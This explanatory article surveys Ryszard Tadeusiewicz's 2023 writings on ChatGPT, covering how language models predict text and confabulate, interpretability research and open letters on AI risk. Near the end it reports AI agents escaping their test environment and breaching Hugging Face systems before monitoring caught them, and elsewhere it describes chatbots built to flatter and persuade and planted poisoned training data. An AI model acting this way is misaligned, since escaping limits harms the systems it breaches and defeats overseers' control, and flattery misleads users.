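# Ryszard Tadeusiewicz on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

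## Who Tadeusiewicz is and where he has spoken about ChatGPT

Ryszard Tadeusiewicz (born 1947) is a Polish computer scientist and a professor at AGH University in Kraków, a leading technical university. He specialises in biocybernetics, the study of how living organisms process information and how engineers can use the same principles in machines. He has built artificial intelligence (AI) systems since the 1970s, mostly for medicine, and he also explains technology to the Polish public in print and on radio. Since 2023 he has also discussed ChatGPT, the conversational program from the American company OpenAI. He thinks highly of AI as an engineering discipline but is sceptical of ChatGPT.

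### Career

Tadeusiewicz received a doctorate in 1975, a higher doctorate in 1980 and the title of professor in 1993, according to AGH University's *Qualifications of the individual for defining area of expertise* (2022). He became deputy rector for research in 1996 and was rector, the head of the university, from January 1998 to 2005. Sieński's *Profesor Ryszard Tadeusiewicz* gives his term as seven years, seven months and four days, the longest unbroken rectorship in Poland at the time. AGH University's *Institutions, Organisations and Scientific Societies in Poland and Abroad* shows that he also chaired the conference of rectors of Polish technical universities for part of that term. The Polish Academy of Sciences elected him a corresponding member in March 2002, according to AGH University, and by 2023 he was signing his articles as a full member. In July 2024 his university made him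 an honorary professor, the highest honour it can give an employee, citing his part in developing biocybernetics, biomedical engineering, medical computing and AI (AGH University, 2024).

His technical work is on neural networks, pattern recognition and their medical uses. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and training sets the strength of the connections. He published a Polish textbook on pattern recognition in 1985 and one on neural networks in 1993. He still co-authors research, and AGH University lists recent joint papers on detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 and on recognising heart rhythms that call for a defibrillator. dblp's bibliography page, *Ryszard Tadeusiewicz*, lists a 2024 joint paper that uses generative adversarial networks to classify bowel polyps. These systems pair one network that produces artificial examples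 with a second that learns to tell them from real ones, so he has worked with generative AI himself, though on medical images and not on language.

Much of his output is popular science. AGH University's *Journalism and commentaries* (2024) puts the number of these publications at more than two hundred. They include the 2021 book *Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji* ("The archipelago of artificial intelligence"), and he has also written children's stories in which a small girl explains household technology to her dachshund. In an undated interview with Radio Kraków, he called popularisation his passion and said that it takes considerable effort. He also said that robots may displace people from repetitive work, but that only a human can devise an entirely new type of car. He was less categorical in a 2011 interview with Academia, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, where he said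 that the brain had the advantage over computers in creative work "for the moment" and that machines might master that as well.

### The conversation program of 1978

Tadeusiewicz has a personal reason to be interested in chatbots, because he worked on one 45 years before he wrote about ChatGPT. In the 1970s he published on automatic speech recognition, on using a computer to choose a therapy for breast cancer, and on an advisory system for judges. In 1978 he and S. Mazoń published a four-page article in the journal *Informatyka* on natural-language conversation between a person and a digital computer. In 1979 they tried to describe a class of such systems in general terms in a three-page paper in *Archiwum Automatyki i Telemechaniki*, an automatic-control journal.

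In *Refleksje nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("Reflections on artificial intelligence"), Tadeusiewicz (2023) calls the result the first working Polish system to hold a typed conversation with a human in Polish, and a "proto-prototype" of a system like ChatGPT. The claim to be first is his own. He repeats it in *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji* ("On the margins of the discussion about artificial intelligence"), an article with the computer scientist Wacław Iszkowski (Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz, 2023). There, the two call their view of the Polish beginnings very subjective and point readers to a different account by another author.

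Neither 2023 article explains how the program chose its replies. The likeness to ChatGPT therefore rests on the user typing ordinary Polish and getting an answer in Polish. The program is unlikely to have worked the way ChatGPT does. ChatGPT depends on learning from large collections of data, and Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz name weak processors and expensive memory as the main obstacles that held back such learning for decades.

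### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code on request. OpenAI released it to the public for free in November 2022. It ran on a model named GPT-3.5. According to Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz, more than 100 million people took an interest in it within two months. In March 2023 OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-4, for subscribers paying 20 dollars a month. Tadeusiewicz's 2023 articles are about these two versions.

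ChatGPT writes its answers with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Politechnika Wrocławska's *Jak działa ChatGPT…* (2024) ("How ChatGPT works") illustrates this prediction step by listing the five most probable continuations that GPT-2, an older model, gives for the opening words "the funniest". The predictions depend on the strengths of the connections inside the network, called parameters. *Interview with ChatGPT* (2022), from Maria Curie-Skłodowska University (UMCS) in Lublin, puts their number at 175 billion and the storage they need at 800 gigabytes.

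### Articles and broadcasts

His public statements on AI from just before ChatGPT to 2026 are few enough to list.

- July 2021: two talks in *W kręgu nauki* ("In the circle of science"), a programme for general listeners on which he is a regular guest. In the first, Radio Kraków had him explain what AI is and how it relates to human intelligence. The second, which Stępień (2021), in *W kręgu nauki*, presented on 24 July, dealt with how AI systems come into being and where their makers find inspiration. ChatGPT was still sixteen months away.
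- 21 April and 12 May 2023: two columns in the history pages of the national daily *Rzeczpospolita*, parts 45 and 46 of a series on how people taught machines to count and think. One is on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine's behaviour matches human thought. The other is on the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual birthplace of the name "artificial intelligence".
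- October 2023: *Refleksje nad sztuczną inteligencją*, five pages in *Napędy i Sterowanie* ("Drives and Control"), a trade monthly for engineers and technicians.
- Last quarter of 2023: *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji*, written with Iszkowski, 22 pages in *Nauka* ("Science"), the quarterly of the Polish Academy of Sciences.
- March to April 2026: the radio series RMF Poland's *Technika dla laika* ("Technology for the layperson"), for a general audience.

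Only titles are available for the *Rzeczpospolita* columns and the RMF episodes, and only brief summaries for the talks of 2021, so none of these can serve as evidence of what he thinks of ChatGPT. Interviews do not provide that evidence either, and the Radio Kraków conversation about children's books and robots does not discuss ChatGPT. His AGH University list of journalism, complete to July 2024, has six entries for 2023 and 2024, all recollections or pieces of university history. His known opinions on ChatGPT therefore come almost entirely from the two articles of autumn 2023.

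The RMF series is the most recent item and the most likely to show whether his opinions have changed. RMF Poland released twenty episodes between 5 March and 28 April 2026, each roughly two or three minutes long and about 45 minutes in all. The episodes broadly follow the field's history. He begins with methods, draughts and chess, up to Garry Kasparov's match against a computer, and moves on to the brain and the perceptron, an early neural network. He then covers ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot), several later kinds of network, and expert systems, which give advice as a human specialist would. The last episode is on ChatGPT and lasts two minutes and 49 seconds.

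"Hamulec dla rozwoju AI" ("A brake on the development of AI") seems to be about the loss of confidence in neural networks around 1970, rather than present-day calls to slow the technology down. It comes right after the perceptron and ELIZA in the series and before the networks of later decades, which is where a historian of AI would cover that loss of confidence. The title alone is not enough to confirm this.

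### The two articles of 2023

The article in *Napędy i Sterowanie* is a reworking of the one in *Nauka*, as Tadeusiewicz says near the beginning. He says he is publishing again because *Nauka* has a very small print run and goes mainly to members of the Academy, and because his thoughts might interest technicians who already use AI or soon will. He adds drily that he is declaring the connection because text-matching software might otherwise flag the article as self-plagiarism.

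He gives the earlier piece's title in a slightly longer form than *Nauka* printed and does not mention its second author. The *Nauka* text contains figures dated 22 September 2023, so the two must have been in preparation at nearly the same time. He may have been working from an earlier draft of his own, but there is no confirmation of this in either text. He describes his version as an expansion, and some passages are longer, including the one on the physicist Roger Penrose, but the whole is far shorter. It leaves out the joint article's explanation of how GPT works and its discussions of copyright, digital avatars, American and European regulation, and cybersecurity.

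Long stretches of the two texts are almost word for word the same, including the history of the Dartmouth conference and a digression on the robots of Greek myth. Both also use the label "stochastic parrot" for language models, meaning a system that recombines text by probability without grasping its meaning. The difference in tone is clearest in how they describe the typical user of ChatGPT. In *Nauka*, this user has only a basic skill in asking questions and gets answers drawn from almost all available knowledge. In the trade monthly, Tadeusiewicz writes that this user may know nothing and, with an apology for his frankness, adds that the user may even be a complete fool. His complaint about self-made experts takes up much more of the solo article, and he warns in its abstract that he puts it "quite categorically". The joint text is harsher about the technology, and the judgement that ChatGPT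 is a blind alley appears only there.

The solo article is also less careful than the joint article in *Nauka*, which is more reliable where they disagree on facts. Tadeusiewicz attributes the public excitement to the general release of "Chat GPT 4", while the joint article correctly credits the free GPT-3.5. He also reports a World Economic Forum forecast of more than 2,025 million new jobs by 2097, evidently a scrambled version of the Forum's 97 million by 2025.

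The solo article is the better source for his opinions, because the two authors of the joint one write as "we" throughout and do not say who drafted what. Iszkowski, who lists his affiliations as the Polish Information Processing Society and the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications, had published his own columns on AI that year in the trade magazine *CRN*. He and Tadeusiewicz cite them in the passages on OpenAI's use of feedback, the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI experiments, and the European Union's definition of an AI system. Iszkowski may have contributed more to those passages than Tadeusiewicz, although both put their names to them.

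Views that appear in both texts, such as the parrot label and the criticism of famous scientists, can safely be attributed to Tadeusiewicz himself. The same is true of views that appear only under his name, including a doubt about whether ever larger language models will keep producing spectacular results. The blind alley claim, the criticism of the pause letter and the whole account of how GPT works and why it makes things up come from both men.

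## Fluent text without understanding: how he explains ChatGPT and its errors

The only detailed explanation of ChatGPT published under Tadeusiewicz's name is a passage of about two pages in the joint *Nauka* article. Its outline of the mechanism is correct, but several details are wrong. He concludes that such a system is a stochastic parrot, which the mechanism alone does not establish.

### The account in *Nauka*

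Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz warn that a full explanation of ChatGPT would take a lot of space and that OpenAI keeps many of the details secret. They say the company "teaches" the model with data from many sources, most of them online, including Wikipedia, Google Books, web pages from Google Search, and posts on Facebook and Twitter. They then describe four versions of the model.

| Model | Year | Parameters | What the two say about it |
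|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Learned from web pages and a set of books |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Managed simple conversations, had trouble with longer passages |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Also learned from Wikipedia, gave false or biased information fairly easily |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.7 trillion (reportedly) | Drew on 45 terabytes of source data, reportedly cost 100 million dollars to train |

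The Polish word *bilion* in the original means trillion, so on these figures the number of parameters grew more than 14,000-fold in five years.

In their version of next-token prediction, GPT always adds the element that fits the preceding text with the greatest probability.

The list of sources is the least reliable part of the account, and Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz cite nothing for it. GPT-1 learned from about 7,000 books that no traditional publisher had issued, according to *Cztery lata temu ChatGPT zadebiutował na rynku* (2026), an article from the Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, lists the training data as a filtered crawl of the web, pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied about 3 per cent of the mix, so it was hardly the "key source" that Iszkowski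 and Tadeusiewicz take it to be. The OpenAI paper also gives their figure of 45 terabytes, but as the size of the web crawl before filtering reduced it to 570 gigabytes. The two seem to have attached a GPT-3 figure to GPT-4. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, so they are right to qualify it with "reportedly".

### An invented example

A small example shows how the same procedure can give both a true answer and a false one. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

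Suppose a user types "The capital of Poland is". The network might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.96, "Kraków" 0.01 and "a" 0.01, and spread the remaining 0.02 over thousands of other tokens. The training text states this fact many times in different wordings, so the correct answer is by far the most probable.

If a user asks for a book on neural networks in beekeeping and nobody has written one, the network still produces a reference in the same way. It can do this because it has learned what a reference looks like from the many book references in its training text.

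| Next piece | Leading candidates | Piece drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | Kowalski 0.21, Nowak 0.19, Wiśniewski 0.08 | Nowak |
| First word of the title | Neural 0.55, Artificial 0.20, Bees 0.09 | Neural |
| City | Warsaw 0.48, Kraków 0.27, Poznań 0.09 | Kraków |
| Year | 2011 0.09, 2008 0.07, 2014 0.07 | 2008 |

With the remaining words filled in, the user reads: Nowak, *Neural Networks in Beekeeping*, Kraków 2008. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it:

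P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the four pieces in the table, this gives 0.19 × 0.55 × 0.27 × 0.07, or about 0.002. This particular book had about one chance in 500 of appearing, but some reference in the same form was almost certain to. The program never compared the result with a library catalogue.

Professor Spurek, a guest on Radio Kraków's *Czy to AI zatrudni nas w firmie?* ("Will AI hire us?"), gives similar examples. A generative model makes things that resemble reality, so it may add to a novel a character who was never in it, or offer a customer a product the company does not sell.

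### The stochastic parrot

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz write that AI systems are essentially stochastic parrots, because they thoughtlessly repeat fragments of text from their data and are guided mainly by statistics. In his solo article, Tadeusiewicz applies the label only to large language models. This is more sensible, because the broader claim would also cover the medical neural networks he has built himself. He uses the label in just one sentence of that article, as a reason to talk less about chatbots and more about professional uses of AI.

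*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) introduced the phrase, although neither of the Polish articles cites it. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote the paper with two colleagues more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Much of it concerns social harm, such as models that absorb prejudice from the web and spread it. The parrot comparison comes from an argument about meaning. A language pairs forms (sounds or letters) with meanings, but a model's training data contains only the forms. People who talk to each other also keep track of what the other person believes and intends, and they do this by habit even when reading a text by someone they have never met. Readers therefore supply the intention and coherence they find in machine text. On this view, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic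 forms" according to probability, with no reference to what they mean.

Bender and Gebru also pointed to evidence that models scoring well on tests of language understanding were relying on accidental clues in the questions. Researchers showed this by removing the clues.

Tadeusiewicz adopted the label without this argument. He stresses repetition, while the original argument stresses the missing link to meaning and intention, so evidence that refutes his version does not necessarily refute the original. In an interview article on the metaphor's short history, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss its effect on public and educational debate and warn that careless metaphors can hide harms.

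### Corrections to the mechanism

A language model has no archive of texts to copy from. It calculates each token from the preceding text and the parameters set during training. It can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training data. Bender and Gebru cite researchers who extracted personal information from a language model in this way and found larger models more susceptible. But models don't normally write by copying. A program that only repeated fragments of its training texts could not have cited the invented book, which no text mentions, unless those fragments were single words, and every writer reuses words.

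ChatGPT also does not always choose the most likely element. In the example above, the program drew "Nowak" although "Kowalski" scored higher. Politechnika Wrocławska bases its explanation on a 2023 essay by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* Wolfram found that always taking the top candidate produced flat text that soon repeated itself, and that occasional lower-ranked choices produced better essays. A setting called temperature controls how often lower-ranked choices occur.

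The most misleading error is the statement that GPT-4 "keeps learning" from news on the internet and from its users' corrections. A released model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. If a user corrects ChatGPT, the correction becomes part of that conversation's text and influences later replies there, but it doesn't affect other users' conversations. Similarly, when a chatbot searches the web, the program adds the pages it finds to the text the model reads. OpenAI can collect conversations and use them to train a later version, which is probably what the two had in mind. A reader who takes them literally would expect a mistake to disappear once enough people had pointed it out.

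They also leave out a stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human ratings of its answers. Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology, blames this stage for chatbots' habit of flattering their users. In *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy* ("The four horsemen of the AI-pocalypse"), he describes it as giving the model "likes" for replies that please people, and people like to hear that they are right. ChatGPT's replies are therefore predictions that its makers have shifted towards what raters approve of.

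### Why models make things up

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz use "hallucination" in two senses. When discussing GPT-3, they mean false or biased information, which they attribute to the lack of any means of checking it. When discussing GPT-4, they mean results that the source data do not confirm. Oddly, the second definition would count a correct new result as a hallucination, but not a falsehood repeated from a website.

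Biecek objects to the word "hallucination" because it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. He prefers "confabulation", the psychologist's term for filling gaps with false memories without intending to lie. When he asked people to vote for the most spectacular AI failure of 2025, two cases came top. The Polish company Exdrog had to justify a suspiciously low bid of 15.5 million zlotys for road maintenance. It submitted 280 pages of AI-generated text citing tax rulings, some of which did not exist, and the appeal body for public procurement excluded it from the tender. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte charged the government 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page report that cited nonexistent academic papers. Deloitte admitted using GPT-4o and returned part of the fee.

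The two Polish authors attribute such errors to OpenAI's failure to verify all the relationships inside the model and to the way the model mixes its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a better explanation. It showed mathematically that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, will produce errors even if the training text contains none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

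Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher. OpenAI's own figures support this. On one test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini almost never declined to answer, and it was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, and it was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent. Both models produce text by prediction, so prediction alone does not determine how often a model invents answers.

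Researchers have also studied how a false reference arises inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025. They broke the network's activity down into components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these affect one another. One group makes the model decline to answer by default, and components that respond to familiar names switch that group off. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write.

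Readers tend to miss such errors because the false answers are as fluent as the true ones. *O czym śnią mikroprocesory* (2026), from the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), cites internal Microsoft documents quoted in *The New York Times*, according to which the makers of AI systems built them to be persuasive rather than truthful. Biecek makes the same complaint in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI expert warns chatbots are built to persuade* (2025).

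### False text that flows back

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz worry that such errors can spread to later models. People publish machine-written text quickly and in bulk, and its errors can get into Wikipedia and other sites, and from there into training data. They call this "poisoning", though they note that the word more often refers to false data planted on purpose. Bender and Gebru described a similar loop in 2021, but for prejudice rather than factual errors.

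They overstate how well Wikipedia is protected. They write that one of 200,000 editors must approve every change, but on the English-language Wikipedia most changes appear immediately and volunteers check them later, if at all.

Experiments have since confirmed that training language models on machine-written text can damage them. Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in July 2024, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successive model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment was harsher than real conditions, because each generation largely replaced the human text with machine text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse when the original human text stayed in the training data.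 The worry about false facts in reference works is still sound, because a few invented citations can mislead readers without harming any model's general performance.

### Whether prediction rules out understanding

We can't conclude that a model understands nothing because it produces text by prediction, since prediction describes its output and not what happens inside it. To predict the token after "36 + 59 =", a network could have memorised the sum or could calculate it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates it, with one pathway that estimates the rough size of the result and another that works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation was much closer to parroting than its arithmetic was.

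The same researchers found that the model planned ahead. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Components for the word "rabbit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Components for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with components for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

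Biecek jokes that language models have no idea that they are making things up, and that they literally have no concepts, since the Polish word *pojęcie* means both. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Texas experiment, in which something that works like a concept determines the answer. Rzeczpospolita's *Eksperci badają, czy AI może zacząć czuć* (2026) adds that representations of human emotions have arisen on their own in the newest models, though a representation of fear is not fear. Researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków are developing a tool for the same kind of inspection. One of them, Adam Wróbel, told Radio Kraków that they can see why a model made a decision. These methods are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues reported that theirs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

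The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence against the idea that models only repeat. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate ones. A proof-checking program can verify the proof line by line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction completely new. Later that month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic problem in logic is. A Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, is weaker evidence, because the mathematician Tristan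 Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

No model could have copied the Unique Games construction or the 3-SAT algorithm from its training data, so these systems do not just "thoughtlessly repeat fragments". They are also far more capable than the GPT-4 that Tadeusiewicz was writing about. Bender and Gebru's version of the claim is harder to refute with mathematics. A computer checks a formal proof by its form alone, ignoring what the symbols mean, so a system that handled only form would do best in this field.

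Everyday facts are a harder test for language models, because an answer has to match the world. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Some of these answers had once been true, so not all of the 14 per cent were invented. The result still supports the part of the parrot claim that matters most to users, that fluency is no sign that a text has been checked against the facts. It does not show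 that the models understand nothing, since people who understand elections also give out-of-date polling hours.

Tadeusiewicz does not say in either article what would count as understanding. The only test he describes is Turing's, as a way to tell the equivalent of human thought from an "artificial juggling of information and concepts", and he does not apply it to ChatGPT. Jones and Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test in 2025. Judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, which was told to play a human character, 73 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent. By this test, GPT-4.5 is more than a parrot. Bender and Gebru would reply that the test measures how readily people find a mind behind fluent text.

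## Who is competent to judge AI: his criticism of chatbot users and famous scientists

In *Refleksje*, Tadeusiewicz spends far more space on the people who talk about AI than on how ChatGPT works. He criticises ordinary users who mistake a few conversations with a chatbot for expertise, and famous scientists who make sweeping claims about AI from outside the field. He is largely right about the users. His case against the scientists is weaker, especially when he dismisses their fear that AI is dangerous, because several of the people who built modern AI share that fear.

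### What a conversation teaches

Tadeusiewicz writes that AI could develop for nearly fifty years because the people who made and used it knew how it worked. An "irrational sphere" opened up with the release of ChatGPT. Anyone can now record a dialogue or generate a picture and show it to the world. In his view, this adds nothing to knowledge of AI or machine learning, yet these supposed researchers consider themselves experts and make pronouncements with great confidence.

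Tadeusiewicz compares ChatGPT users who think themselves experts on AI to participants in the electrical parlour games of the eighteenth century. Someone rubbed a spinning glass globe to produce a charge and led it to a person hanging from the ceiling on insulating silk straps. That person could tell the company how his hair had stood on end, how sparks had jumped from his finger to a metal figure in the floor, and how "electric kisses" tasted. According to Tadeusiewicz, this person thought himself an expert but knew about as much about electricity as a ChatGPT user knows about AI. If people had stopped there, electricity would never have been useful to them.

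The comparison is valid as a point about causes, since people can't tell what produced a spark or a chatbot's reply just by observing it. But a career in AI does not fully protect against error. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz wrongly wrote that GPT-4 keeps learning from its users' corrections.

The comparison is less convincing as history, because the games and the research were closely connected. In 1730 the English experimenter Stephen Gray suspended a boy from silk cords to find out whether the human body conducts electricity. Georg Matthias Bose, who made the electric kiss famous, was a professor of physics, and Benjamin Franklin began studying electricity after seeing a travelling lecturer's demonstrations.

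The man on the straps could also do little except report his sensations, whereas a ChatGPT user can vary a question and check the answers. A lawyer who finds that a chatbot cited a nonexistent ruling has learned something about its reliability, even without knowing what a neural network is. Careful checking can teach people a good deal about what the program gets wrong, though chatting teaches them little about how it works.

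The joint article is calmer about these users. There, Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz write that the first enthusiasm of such "researchers" passed fairly quickly.

### Hawking, Penrose, Tononi and Edelman

Tadeusiewicz titles his section on scientists "Opinions of authorities. But not those who know about AI!" His first example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who spoke "very categorically" about the "alleged" dangers of AI to humanity. Neither article explains what Hawking feared. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that a machine matching human intelligence could redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Tadeusiewicz objects that Hawking never built AI or worked with it professionally, but he does not answer Hawking's argument.

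He gives more attention to Roger Penrose, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on black holes and tried to prove in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that AI is impossible. Penrose relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any consistent system of axioms, F, that covers the arithmetic of whole numbers and whose rules a computer could follow. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, while a machine limited to F can never prove it, so human understanding must be more than running a program.

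Tadeusiewicz calls Penrose's books a pleasure to read and asks whether the theorem rules out AI, but he does not say where the argument goes wrong. The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about the complete rules of their own thinking. Even if Penrose were right, machines would lack only one kind of insight and could still do most useful work, including the AI proofs of 2026.

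Penrose also held that thinking can be understood only through quantum mechanics. Tadeusiewicz objects in *Refleksje* that quantum mechanics describes the microworld of elementary particles, while the brain belongs to the macroworld. This objection is weak because quantum effects can also show up on a large scale, as they do in lasers and superconductors. The physicist Max Tegmark made a much stronger one in 2000. He calculated that delicate quantum states in a warm brain would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, too soon to affect thought, since nerve cells take thousandths of a second to fire. Penrose's supporters dispute the figure.

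His other two examples are brain researchers. Giulio Tononi, a neurobiologist and psychiatrist, developed integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Gerald Edelman argued that the brain develops by selecting among groups of nerve cells, much as evolution selects among organisms. In *Refleksje*, Tadeusiewicz calls Edelman's work very valuable. He criticizes unnamed writers who transfer it "rather mechanically" to AI, or who cite Edelman, Tononi and Penrose to argue that AI cannot exist.

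That objection is sound. A theory of consciousness does not limit what an unconscious machine can do, and Tononi himself has argued that a digital computer could behave intelligently with almost no consciousness. The joint article is less fair to Edelman. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz write that his 1972 Nobel Prize, for work on antibodies, does not entitle him to give binding opinions on consciousness or AI. But Edelman spent the following decades on neuroscience, and his institute built robots controlled by simulated brains, so he was familiar with the subject.

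### Strong and weak AI

Tadeusiewicz therefore rejects both the claim that AI threatens mankind and the claim that it is impossible. Both articles leave open whether AI already exists and say only that the *desire* for it certainly does. They add that nobody has yet built the thinking machines that the Dartmouth participants expected within a few years.

In *Nauka*, he and Iszkowski distinguish strong AI, fully equivalent to human intelligence, from weak AI, the ability to solve practical problems efficiently. They write that only weak AI matters to engineers like themselves. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, defined strong AI differently, as the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

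The distinction is a good answer to Penrose, because a program does not need to equal a human being to read X-rays. But it does not address fears about safety. A program that is very good at breaking into computers is weak AI by this definition, and it can do serious harm without being conscious or matching people at anything else.

### The dangers he accepts

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz write that AI systems do not currently threaten societies, because apart from "flooding" screens with their output they have no direct influence on decisions or actions. They say this will hold only until "less sensible" users with the power to make decisions start acting uncritically on the programs' suggestions, and they stress that such decisions would still be the users' own.

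Elsewhere in the article they are more worried. They describe bots that spread false news or simulate public support, and animated doubles of real people that viewers would mistake for the originals. By their account, the American journalist Joanna Stern made such a double of herself. Her colleagues came close to detecting it in remote meetings, but her bank carried out its instructions.

They are most concerned about computer security. AI can detect an attack faster than human observers can, but attackers can use it just as well to find weak points. The two foresee AI systems fighting each other in an escalation that people could stop only by cutting the power. They write that states are already waging cyberwar against each other, and that attackers could plant false data in a language model, so "someone else may win the election". They also quote Vladimir Putin's remark that AI is as important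 to Russia as nuclear missiles were to the Soviet Union.

All this is hard to reconcile with the assurance that societies are not under threat. The assurance is also out of date, because AI systems now act as well as write. In an interview for naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?") in September 2026, the mathematician Marcin Marciniak described an incident from that July. During internal security tests, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got round the limits of their test environment and reached the internet. They breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI's monitoring detected them and its security team stepped in.

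The two raise competence again when they discuss regulation, complaining that politicians, lawyers, sociologists, economists and corporate lobbyists are writing the rules while hardly anyone asks computer scientists. They fear that worried societies will demand restrictions so strict that useful applications suffer. But they don't trust the industry to police itself either. They call the voluntary safety promises that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 more symbolic than substantive, and they see a conflict of interest in companies paying for and supervising their own safety tests.

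### The open letters of 2015 and 2023

Both articles say that Hawking signed a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and that the letter called for abandoning work on AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the letter in question, contains no call to stop or even slow down. The signatories recommended *more* research, aimed at making AI systems reliable and beneficial. They summed up their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and thought that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty.

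The letter's first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Cambridge centre on existential risk that Hawking advised. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the founders of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who led the revival of neural networks, also signed, as did the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. *AI Magazine*, a journal for AI researchers, printed the text that December under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

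A different letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), did ask for a limited halt. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit. The letter states that this is not "a pause on AI development in general". Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread the letter as a ban on research.

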